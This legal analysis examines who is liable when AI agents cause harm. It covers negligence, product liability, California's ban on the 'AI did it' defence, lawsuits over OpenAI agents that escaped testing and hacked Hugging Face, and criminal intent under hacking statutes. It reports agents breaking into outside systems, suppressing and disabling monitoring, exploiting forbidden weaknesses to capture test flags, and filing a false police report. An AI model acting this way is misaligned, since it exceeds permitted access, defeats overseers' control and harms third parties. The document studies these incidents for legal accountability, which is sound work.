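Arranged ignorance is harder to prove because it consists partly of things that people didn't do. V could compare this job with S's normal practice. If S's intelligence service usually demanded weekly reports from contractors and asked for none this time, the change would need an explanation. Missing reports would prove much less if S never asked any contractor for them. An officer's message telling the contractor not to send details would also be useful evidence, as would an earlier warning that the agent tended to attack whatever it could reach.

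If the attack was an accident, S or the contractor might have tests showing that the agent normally avoided hospitals, or written limits that it broke. Their response to the attack would also be evidence. OpenAI stopped the tests, contacted the victim and published an account. If the contractor stopped the agent within minutes of learning about the hospitals and gave V the means to restore its network, its claim of an accident would be more believable than if it waited a week. But a guilty operator can also stop an attack once it has achieved its purpose, so a quick shutdown wouldn't prove that the attack was an accident.

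Investigators can sometimes rerun the same model with the same goal and tools in a safe copy of the network. If the agent disabled the simulated hospital in 60 of 100 runs, an operator who had tested it even briefly would probably have seen the danger. An accident would be much more plausible if this happened once in 1,000 runs. The reruns would show what the operator could have discovered, though not what it knew, and the results would depend on how closely the copy matched V's real network.

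Such an experiment requires access to the right version of the model. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI moved the affected research models into restricted storage, so outsiders could repeat the events only with OpenAI's cooperation. The contractor in the hospital example rented a commercial model, and the model's provider might agree to preserve that version for V. If the contractor had instead altered an open-weight model and run it on its own machines, the contractor could delete the only copy of the altered version.

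In the rival example, the rival has an easier task because it doesn't have to connect a contractor to a government. In an ordinary civil lawsuit it usually needs only a preponderance of evidence, and in many countries a court can order the firm to hand over its instructions, settings and emails. If the firm has deleted them, the judge in some legal systems may assume that they would have hurt the firm's case. V can also ask S for its records, but S can refuse.

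## When a company answers for its agent

Suppose the rival in the earlier example has obtained the firm's records, and they show that the firm's sales agent made the false claims. The firm can still reply that nobody there told the agent to lie. How much this helps depends on the kind of legal claim the rival brings, because private law can make a firm pay in several ways, which require different things of the victim.

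### Employees, authority and ratification

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer is not at fault. If a salesman invents a story about a competitor to win an order, his employer is normally liable, even if the staff handbook forbids lying. In American law, an employee leaves the scope of employment mainly by pursuing a purpose of their own unrelated to serving the employer.

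Other rules of agency law concern authority, and matter most for contracts. A legal agent has actual authority if what the principal has said or done leads it to reasonably believe that the principal wants it to act. It has apparent authority if something the principal did leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the principal wants the agent to act. A company that gives someone the title of sales manager may therefore have to honour an ordinary discount the manager offers, even if it had privately forbidden discounts. Apparent authority can also make a principal liable for false statements that an agent makes in its name.

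A principal can also become bound after the act, by ratifying it. If it accepts an unauthorised act as its own, or behaves in a way that only acceptance would explain, the law treats the act as authorised from the start. Ratification resembles a state's adoption of a private act under Article 11, but it is easier to prove because keeping the profits can be enough. The principal must normally know the important facts, but a firm that asks for no reports may still ratify an act if it knows enough to make a reasonable person investigate and takes the benefit without doing so.

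AI agents fall outside these rules because the American *Restatement (Third) of Agency* requires both parties to an agency relationship to be persons, meaning individuals, organisations or other bodies that can hold rights and owe obligations. The comment that classes programs as instrumentalities adds that when a program malfunctions in ways its user never anticipated, the legal consequences for the user are the same as with any other tool. The rules would also fit AI agents poorly, since actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes.

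Strictly speaking, a firm can't be vicariously liable for an AI agent, because vicarious liability covers another person's wrong and a program can't commit one. But if the agent is the firm's tool, its messages are the firm's own, so the firm can still be liable. American contract law already works this way. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, programs can form a binding contract even if no human reviewed its terms.

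It is harder to hold a company liable for its agent when the wrong requires a state of mind. If a salesman lies, the employer is liable for an act the salesman knew was dishonest, but if a program generates the same false statement, there may be no one at the firm who was dishonest. Treating the program as a tool establishes who published the statement, but not that anyone knew it was false.

### Why control is a bad test

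Courts could close this gap by treating an AI agent like an employee. An employer's liability depends largely on its right to control how employees do their work, so a business is usually not liable for the wrongs of an independent contractor, who decides how to do the work. Kolt warns that if courts naively applied this distinction to AI agents, a firm could reduce its liability by controlling its agent less. The effective control test gives states a similar reason to supervise their contractors loosely.

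If a court classed an AI agent as an independent contractor, the victim might have nobody to sue, whereas a human contractor at least has money or insurance.

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose holding the people and companies that design, deploy and use AI programs to objective standards, which the law already uses for people, instead of looking for the program's intentions. They describe AI programs as agents that act on behalf of people and create risks for others, but have no intentions in the human sense. If liability depended on intention, using a program might protect everyone behind it. Under objective standards, a court can presume that someone intended the foreseeable results of their acts, require reasonable care, or impose liability without fault. Ayres and Balkin also argue that nobody should owe a lower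 duty of care because they replaced a human with an AI.

Ayres and Balkin use defamation as one of their main examples. American public figures who sue for defamation must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The rule exists so that fear of lawsuits doesn't stop people from discussing public affairs. Ayres and Balkin argue that a program has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence. They would compare a program that produces defamatory statements to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist.

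This argument is persuasive for a sales agent that invents facts. It is weaker when a newspaper or campaign group uses AI to write criticism that its staff believe, because the law could still frighten those people. But judging a firm by its conduct instead of its intention removes the incentive to stay ignorant of what its agent does, since a firm that supervises less is less likely to meet a standard of reasonable care.

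### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, a victim must prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused damage of a kind the law compensates. The victim doesn't have to show that the agent did anything "wrong", or that anyone wanted the harm. The claim is about what people did when they built the agent, chose its tools, wrote its goal and decided how closely to watch it.

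In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand, in a case about a barge that had broken loose, expressed reasonable care as a comparison. A defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is smaller than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a firm could pay $5,000 a year to have someone sample its sales agent's messages, and that sampling would reliably prevent a smear campaign that would cost a rival $1 million. If, without sampling, the agent has a 2 percent chance each year of starting such a campaign, the expected loss is $20,000 a year, so the firm should have paid for the sampling. Judges rarely have such figures, but the comparison shows why cheap precautions matter. A one-line ban on false claims takes almost no effort to add, so a firm that had any grounds to think its agent might lie would need an unusually good reason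 for leaving it out.

The harm must also have been foreseeable. Courts generally ask whether a reasonable defendant would have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, not the exact sequence of events. This matters for AI agents because their steps are hard to predict, while the general risks are often well known. A firm might not foresee that its agent would pose as a dissatisfied customer on a particular forum, but it could know that language models sometimes invent facts.

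Proving carelessness may be harder. The victim needs to know how the firm set up its agent and what other firms do, and a new industry's customs are not yet settled. A large developer may also have had warnings that a small business using its product never saw, so the developer can be negligent in an accident for which the small business would not be.

Another obstacle is that negligence law, which readily compensates for injury and damaged property, often does not compensate for lost income alone. After a gas leak near Los Angeles that began in 2015, thousands of residents moved away and local shops lost business. The Supreme Court of California held in 2019 that the shops could not recover purely economic losses from the gas company in negligence. A hospital patient injured by a cyber attack is therefore in a much better position than a company that only loses customers.

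### Product liability

In a product liability case, the victim sues the maker or seller of the agent, and not usually the business that uses it. The victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. American law distinguishes manufacturing defects, where one item departs from its intended design, from design defects and inadequate warnings. The victim doesn't have to prove carelessness for a manufacturing defect, but for a design defect many states require proof that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. That requirement makes design defect cases much like negligence cases.

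Most failures of AI agents would probably count as design defects, because every copy of the software has the same tendency. A victim might point to a filter the developer left out, or to an approval step that a competing agent has. One bad run would not be enough to prove a defect, since the same agent might behave well in the next thousand.

American lawyers still dispute whether software is a "product", because product liability law developed around physical goods. Lawsuits over chatbots are testing this. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) discusses the product liability theories in a California case whose plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT caused a 23-year-old user's mental illness and suicide. Florida has sued OpenAI and its chief executive for negligence and strict liability, among other things, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led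 lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. These cases concern what a chatbot told its users. An agent that injures a stranger raises fewer questions about free speech, but the stranger's connection to the product is less direct than a user's.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, however the supplier delivers it, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Member states must put the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. When courts judge whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer also can't escape liability by showing that a defect appeared after release if it came from software or updates within the manufacturer's control.

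The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. Where technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume a defect or causation if the claimant shows that the presumed fact is likely. The defendant may rebut these presumptions.

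But only individuals can claim under the directive. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that the claimant doesn't use exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover purely economic loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination. If the hospital attack had happened in an EU country, an injured patient might have a claim over a defective AI product, but the hospital could not use the directive to recover the cost of rebuilding its network, and the firm's rival could not use it either.

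A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with some of these cases. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to cover fault-based claims, including claims by companies. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed a causal link between a defendant's fault and what its AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year. Fault-based claims over AI therefore still depend on each member state's law.

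### "The AI did it"

Whichever claim the victim brings, the defendant may raise the autonomy defence, arguing that it isn't liable because the AI caused the harm on its own. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024.

Jake Moffatt wanted to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on Air Canada's website said customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The chatbot's answer linked to a page stating that the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied afterwards and was refused.

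Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The member found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot, and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The member also found that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees.

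The decision doesn't bind other courts, and its facts made it an easy case. The chatbot gave its wrong answer on the airline's own site, in the airline's name, to a customer the airline had invited to ask. A case about an agent that leaves its assigned task and injures a stranger would be harder, because the defendant could dispute whether the harm was foreseeable as well as whether the agent's words were the defendant's own.

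Under section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

The section does not by itself make anyone liable. A plaintiff must still prove every part of an existing claim, and a defendant may still bring evidence on causation and foreseeability, show that other people or companies were partly at fault, and raise any other defence the law allows. For example, a firm could argue that the harm would have happened without its agent, or that a customer had switched off the safety settings.

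The forbidden argument is close to the permitted ones. A company can't argue that it isn't liable because its agent acted autonomously, but it can argue that no reasonable company could have foreseen what the agent did, using much of the same evidence. The section probably matters most where a defendant admits launching an agent but argues that the agent's later choices broke the chain of causation. A stranger's deliberate crime can sometimes break that chain, but a defendant in California can no longer argue that its own software's choices did so.

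English law reaches a similar position without a special statute. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, issued one on AI harms. It starts from the principle that an AI system has no legal personality and so can't itself be liable, which defeats the argument Air Canada seemed to make. The same principle rules out vicarious liability for an AI system, so victims must mostly rely on negligence and other claims against the people behind it.

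### Two lawsuits over the Hugging Face breach

Two lawsuits in San Francisco Superior Court test these ideas on the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit based in New York, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on 29 September. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued them on 16 November. Both cases are at an early stage, and the details below that come from the complaints are allegations.

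| | LASST v. OpenAI | California v. OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Unfair Competition Law, relying on California's computer crime statute | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance |
| Main allegation | OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems, or caused its agents to | OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it |
| What the plaintiff wants | Injunctions and legal fees | Injunction, abatement of the nuisance, disgorgement of profits, and civil penalties |
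| OpenAI's reply | The suit is "completely without merit" | The suit singles OpenAI out over a problem that every major lab has identified |

LASST's claim is indirect because the agents entered a company's computers, not LASST's. California's computer crime statute lets the owner or lessee of a computer sue. The Unfair Competition Law is broader. It prohibits "unlawful" and "unfair" business practices and lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other laws, but a private plaintiff must itself have lost money or property. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours of work to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the breach. In 2023, the Supreme Court of California accepted that an organisation can sometimes sue on this basis, provided it didn't spend the time on the lawsuit itself.

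LASST wants the court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without authorisation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It is not asking for damages, which private plaintiffs can't obtain under that law.

LASST cites section 1714.46 to stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents, not the company, did the hacking. But the computer crime statute requires that a defendant acted "knowingly", so OpenAI could still reply that none of its employees knew about the attack while it was happening. The section doesn't block that reply, because it denies part of the claim rather than blaming the AI's autonomy. LASST anticipates this by alleging that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz,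 2026).

The public evidence for actual knowledge looks weak, since OpenAI's monitoring staff did not recognise the attack until days later. LASST makes a stronger case for carelessness. It alleges that OpenAI ran the tests without the classifiers that normally stop its models from pursuing dangerous cyber activity, gave the agents tasks they could not solve as intended, and resumed testing on 7 July, after agents had taken over an internal system. These allegations support the claim of an "unfair" practice better than the claim of knowing access.

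The wording of the requested injunction raises the same issue. One order would prohibit OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers. If OpenAI's agents escaped again and nobody at the company noticed for a week, OpenAI could argue that it had obeyed. Lotz reports that LASST also wants an order against unfair practices that threaten the public with serious harm, which would extend to how OpenAI runs its tests.

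For its public nuisance claim, California doesn't need to show that anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack as it happened. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. California has used public nuisance law against manufacturers before. In 2017, an appeal court held that companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for homes while knowing its dangers. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the nuisance is the danger OpenAI's testing poses to computers connected to the internet. Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Section 1714.46 leaves both sides free to bring evidence about foreseeability.

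Bonta also alleges deception, saying that OpenAI failed to follow its own policies after assuring the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, adds the allegation, based on OpenAI's own reporting in October, that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

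According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If many of those losses came before July, they would be strong evidence that OpenAI should have expected another. But the complaint gives no dates for them, and it mentions them in a passage about incidents that OpenAI and others have identified since the breach. A loss of control that happened in August, or that OpenAI discovered only in September, could not have warned it in July. Later incidents still support an injunction, which depends on what is likely to happen next.

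Bonta lists several other incidents, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). Some involved the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. In another, agents gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's own passwords and keys.

California is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted one for each of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack, OpenAI would owe $1.75 million, a trivial sum for the company. If it counted misleading statements by the number of people they reached, the total could be very large. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, based on a count of its misleading communications about pelvic mesh implants.

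OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that since the breach the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. These steps may persuade a judge that a broad injunction is unnecessary, but they do less to answer the claim that OpenAI was careless in July.

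OpenAI's objection that California has singled it out has some basis. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which LASST's founder Tyler Whitmer helped bring, names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX companies as well as OpenAI. Among other incidents, it alleges that an AI agent submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. But the fact that other companies have the same problem would not normally excuse OpenAI, and could even count against it, since a widely known risk is easier to foresee.

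None of these three suits relies mainly on product liability, which covers products a company has sold or supplied. The attack came mostly from an unreleased research model. A developer's internal tests can injure outsiders before any product is on the market.

### If OpenAI had said nothing

OpenAI identified itself as the source of the attack and then published a long account of it. Bot Mutiny notes that much of LASST's complaint comes from that account and from METR's report, which relied on data OpenAI supplied. The suits may show how a court will treat a firm that has disclosed its part, but they don't show how a victim would fare against one that deleted the files and kept quiet, because a plaintiff can't use section 1714.46 without first identifying a defendant.

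In California, a victim that doesn't know whom to sue can file against unnamed "Doe" defendants and then ask the court for subpoenas to identify them. Bonta's complaint names "DOES 1-100" alongside OpenAI, in case others turn out to be involved. Hugging Face, for instance, could have sought account records from the outside service where the agents stored files. This works if some company has kept the records and the court can compel it to produce them.

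Subpoenas may not produce much, even when the defendant is known. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September and alleges that it replied with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes the allegation that OpenAI withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". OpenAI says it cooperated, and a court may have to decide who is right. Fifteen states had also demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

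A silent firm would also avoid some of the allegations against OpenAI. California's deception claim depends on public promises about safety, and a company that made no such promises would be harder to accuse of deception. More worryingly, a company deciding whether to confess can see that OpenAI's disclosures supplied material for the cases against it. Concealment carries risks if investigators later discover it, but a firm that thinks discovery is unlikely may prefer those risks to the risks of confessing.

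Some victims also don't want to sue. Hugging Face is not a party to either case. Whitmer said LASST went ahead because the obvious plaintiff was doing nothing, and suggested there were "structural reasons" for this. A smaller company may depend on a large AI developer for business or goodwill, and if the victim won't sue, the right to bring a private claim gives the developer little reason to be careful.

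### The rival sues the firm

The firm in the rival example would probably be liable if a human salesman had spread the same false claims to win back customers, because the salesman would have been doing the firm's work, even if he did it badly. With an AI agent, the rival can't use vicarious liability in its ordinary form. Apparent authority doesn't help either, because the agent wrote under invented names and nobody who read the posts thought the firm was speaking.

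The rival's best claim in the United States is probably false advertising under the federal Lanham Act. The rival must show that the firm made a false or misleading statement of fact in commercial advertising or promotion, that the statement was likely to influence buyers, and that it hurt the rival's business. The rival does not have to prove that the firm knew the statement was false. If the agent is the firm's tool, its posts are the firm's promotion, and its independence matters very little. The firm might argue that a few scattered posts are not "advertising", but that argument would be harder to make about a sustained campaign aimed at former customers.

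Other claims depend more on what people at the firm knew or did. Trade libel, which covers false statements about a company's goods, generally requires knowledge of the falsehood or reckless disregard for the truth, so the rival would need evidence about a person's state of mind. Ordinary defamation is easier to prove in many states if the rival isn't a public figure, because carelessness about the truth can be enough. The rival could then point out that the firm gave its agent a broad goal, didn't ban false claims and asked for no reports. A negligence claim would rest on the same facts but might fail because the rival lost only sales. A product liability claim against the company that sold the software might fail for the same reason.

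The missing reports therefore help the firm less than similar ignorance helps a state under the effective control test. In a claim based on carelessness, they are part of the case against the firm. It may have been careless even if the reports were missing only because no one thought a sales agent needed watching. If a manager avoided the reports because they suspected lies, the firm is in a worse position and may face higher damages. The rival can win the false advertising claim without establishing why the reports were missing.

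Suppose the rival then sends the firm a letter with copies of the posts, and the firm lets the agent continue because sales are rising. The firm now knows what its agent is doing and is keeping the benefit, so this would be a good case for ratification if courts applied it to AI agents by analogy. They would hardly need to, because a firm that leaves its own software running after such a letter is choosing to publish what the software writes.

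In a civil case, a human intermediary can still protect a firm better than an AI agent does. If the firm had hired an outside marketing agency to run the AI agent, the agency would be both the operator and an independent contractor. The rival would then have to prove that the firm had authorised the false claims, had been careless in choosing or supervising the agency, or had knowingly accepted the results.

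## Intent, knowledge and agreement when an AI agent does the act

The rival can win its false advertising claim without proving what anyone at the firm knew. But most serious crimes, and some civil wrongs such as trade libel, require a state of mind as well as an act. An AI agent can separate the two, because it does the act but has no mind that the law recognises, while the people behind it may have only typed a goal.

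US enforcement authorities have said they are confident that existing law can deal with AI. In *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, Peterson and Nolette (2025) doubt this for criminal cases in particular, because in most of them the defendant's state of mind determines whether the conduct was wrongful.

### Intent, knowledge, recklessness and wilful blindness

Suppose a driver takes a sealed parcel of drugs across a border. The driver's guilt may depend on which state of mind a prosecutor can prove:

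- The driver acts with intent if delivering drugs is the aim.
- The driver acts with knowledge if they are practically certain that the parcel contains drugs, even if they only want the delivery fee.
- The driver is reckless if they are aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it contains drugs and take it anyway.
- The driver is wilfully blind if they believe it very probably contains drugs and deliberately avoid finding out.

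A driver who should have thought about what they were carrying, but never did, is only negligent. Negligence is enough for many civil claims but rarely for a serious crime.

Courts often treat wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. The leading American definition comes from a 2011 Supreme Court case, which held that a wilfully blind person must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A Hong Kong company had copied a French competitor's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling the lawyer about the copying. The Court found that the company met both conditions.

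Someone is wilfully blind only if they both suspect wrongdoing and take a step to keep from confirming it, such as avoiding reports.

### Innocent agents

Criminal law has long dealt with people who use an unwitting person to commit a crime. Suppose a thief asks a child to fetch a stranger's bicycle, saying it is the thief's own, and the child does so. The law calls the child an "innocent agent" and treats the thief as having stolen the bicycle directly.

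An AI agent fits this doctrine well when its operator wants the crime committed. If the manager in the rival example had told the sales agent to accuse the rival of selling dangerous products, knowing the accusation was false, it would make no difference that software wrote the posts. Courts may not need the doctrine, which developed for human intermediaries, because they can treat the agent as a tool.

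The doctrine makes the person behind the act responsible for it, but only if that person had a guilty mind. The thief knew that the bicycle belonged to someone else, whereas a manager who types "win back customers" may not know of anything wrongful in what the agent will do.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) recounts an old English poisoning case in which events departed from the plan. A man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murder, although his wife had innocently delivered the poison. Archer, who had advised Saunders to poison his wife, was not guilty as an accessory to the child's death because he had never agreed to that killing.

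A person who gives an agent a vague goal can still have enough intent to be guilty if the goal itself is criminal. Under section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person must intend to gain access to a computer and know that the access is unauthorised, but does not need to have a particular computer in mind. If the contractor in the hospital example launched an agent to break into networks in V, the contractor could be guilty under a law like this without thinking of a hospital. In the rival example, the firm's goal is lawful, so the manager's guilt would depend on further evidence of what the manager knew or wanted.

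### Krook's twenty combinations

Krook examines how criminal law applies to AI agents that hire people. An agent with a payment card can recruit workers through freelance websites, and one platform, RentAHuman, exists for this purpose. In February 2026, an agent advertised for someone to bring its user a cold Pepsi at the door of a Barcelona club. An agent could split a crime into errands that look equally harmless, such as buying fertiliser, renting storage space and finding out where a sports event will take place. The people who run the errands might be innocent agents, carrying out a plan they never see.

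Krook, who relies mainly on English law, sets out five scenarios:

1. An operator asks an agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme that the operator never wanted.
2. An operator deliberately uses an agent to commit a crime, such as a bank robbery, after getting past the model's safeguards.
3. Nobody can identify the operator.
4. Several people instruct an agent together, with no clear chain of command.
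5. An operator starts a team of agents, which instruct other agents and eventually hire people.

For each scenario, Krook asks whether the operator, the AI agent, the model's developer and the hired worker would be criminally liable.

| Scenario | Operator | AI agent | Developer | Hired worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent departs from a lawful goal | No | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| Criminal operator | Yes | No | Possibly, for criminal negligence | Depends on knowledge |
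| Unknown operator | No | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Group of operators | Depends on intent | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Team of agents | Depends on intent | No | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

Of 20 combinations, Krook counts one in which someone is clearly liable, ten in which liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine with no liability. The table, however, has only eight conditional answers and eight plain noes. It also has three "unlikely" answers for developers, and Krook's totals work if two of these count as conditional and one as a no.

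The figure of nine overstates the gap, because five of the nine concern the AI agent itself. No legal system can currently convict a program, so those five would remain without liability even if the law dealt perfectly with everyone else. Of the 15 combinations that involve people or companies, Krook finds no liability in four.

One of those four is the unknown operator, who in Krook's table has asked the agent to commit a crime. This person is guilty but hasn't been caught, and a new definition of intent would not solve that problem, though better records might.

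The hardest case is the operator whose agent turns a lawful request into a pyramid scheme. Krook concludes that the operator is not responsible, because the scenario stipulates that they had no criminal intent and were shocked by the result. That is correct for a crime that requires intent or knowledge, but small changes to the facts could change the answer. If the operator's previous agent had also started a scam, launching another with the same instruction might be reckless. An operator who discovers the scheme and keeps collecting the money acts with knowledge from then on. The table assumes the operator is innocent and leaves open how a court would establish that.

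Some of Krook's statements about accomplices are also out of date. Krook cites a 1985 judgment to say that an operator who plans one crime is liable for a larger crime of the same kind if they foresaw it as a possibility. In 2016 the UK Supreme Court held in *R v Jogee* that this rule was a mistake. Foresight is evidence that an accomplice intended to help with the larger crime, but it does not replace that intention. Krook also suggests that people who merely assist usually escape liability if the planned crime never happens. But since 2008 England has had separate offences of encouraging or assisting a crime, which apply even if nobody commits it.

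### The US hacking statute and the test escapes

In July and August 2026, several AI companies disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models had entered three organisations' systems. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* adds that one of Meta's models hacked another company during a test. Meta said an outside evaluation firm had given the model internet access by mistake.

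Lawyers disagreed about whether these companies had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking statute. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) sets out the Act's main offences, each with its own mental element. One covers anyone who "intentionally" accesses a protected computer without authorisation and obtains information. Another requires an intent to defraud. A third covers anyone who knowingly sends code and intentionally causes damage with it. The statute also covers anyone who intentionally gains unauthorised access and "recklessly" causes damage as a result.

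Above the Law's *OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* argues that OpenAI's own account seems to describe every element of a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The models entered protected computers without authorisation, used stolen credentials, obtained information and were plainly trying to get in. Prosecutors have brought CFAA cases over much less serious conduct, charging the activist Aaron Swartz with 13 felonies for bulk-downloading academic articles he was entitled to read.

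But this account attributes the intent to the models. OpenAI's staff had not told them to attack Hugging Face and had tried to contain them. Above the Law accepts this and compares reducing a model's safeguards for a hacking test to removing a car's brakes for a crash test. It concludes that the people at OpenAI have a very good case that they are not criminally responsible.

Cohen and colleagues, however, argue that running a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to outside networks could count as recklessly disregarding a known risk. They cite the 1991 appeal of Robert Morris, a student whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers. The court upheld his conviction even though the program spread without further direction from him. They also cite a 2021 case in which a judge let a customer's claim go ahead after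 Porsche's remote software update unintentionally damaged a car.

The recklessness argument has a gap because, in the provision it relies on, recklessness applies to the damage, while the access must still be intentional. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche chose to send its update to customers' cars. OpenAI, by contrast, intended its models to break into programs inside a test. Its staff may have been careless or even reckless about an escape, but that is not the same as intending to access Hugging Face.

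There was evidence that the models might stray from their assigned task. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points to a May 2026 paper, co-written by OpenAI researchers, on the test the models were taking. In its experiments, GPT-5.5 captured 210 "flags", the hidden markers that prove a successful break-in, but only 120 counted because it captured the other 90 through weaknesses it was not supposed to use. This is evidence of foreseeability and perhaps of recklessness, but it doesn't show that anyone meant the models to leave the test and enter another company's systems.

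Anthropic's case for innocence is somewhat stronger than OpenAI's. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit*, some of its models had been told that everything around them was a simulation, but a configuration error made this false. A human tester given the same false information would probably lack criminal intent too. OpenAI's agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment. If the law ever attributed a model's apparent intentions to its operator, it might treat the two companies differently.

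In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose judging "artificial intentionality" by a set of factors, while rejecting legal personhood for AI. According to Above the Law's summary, they hold that legal intent depends on how a system functions, not on whether it has an inner life. Their approach would help a court describe what a model was doing, but the court would still need a reason to attribute the model's aim to a person or company.

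An appeal court avoided that issue in August 2026. Amazon had sued Perplexity because the AI assistant in its Comet browser shopped on Amazon's site for users after Amazon had forbidden it. Stockopedia reports that one judge asked at the hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The court instead ruled on who had accessed Amazon's computers. It called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" and held that, on the facts before it, the user had gained access with the tool's help. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court therefore lifted a preliminary order against Perplexity, under both the CFAA and California's computer crime statute.

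The ruling doesn't protect OpenAI or Anthropic much, because no outside customer was using the models in their tests. Each company launched its own agents, so if any person accessed the victims' computers, it was the company. Techdirt makes a similar point, though it reports a general view that CFAA charges are unlikely because nobody at either company decided to break in. The ruling is more worrying for ordinary users, who could face claims when their agents enter websites that have banned them.

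In June 2026, President Trump ordered the attorney general to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order may change which cases prosecutors pursue, but it can't remove the statute's intent requirement.

British law has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) finds that the section 1 offence would not seem to cover OpenAI's conduct, and raises the possibility of a new offence of negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real harm. The firm also expects the next company to find it harder to argue that an escape was unforeseeable. That would help a victim prove negligence more than it would help a prosecutor prove intent.

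Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document each decision to reduce a model's safeguards, including the risks they considered and who approved it. Such a record could show that a company took care, but it could also prove that the company was aware of the risk, which a prosecutor must show to establish recklessness. A company that keeps no records avoids creating this evidence, but it has less to defend itself with if someone accuses it of ignoring the danger.

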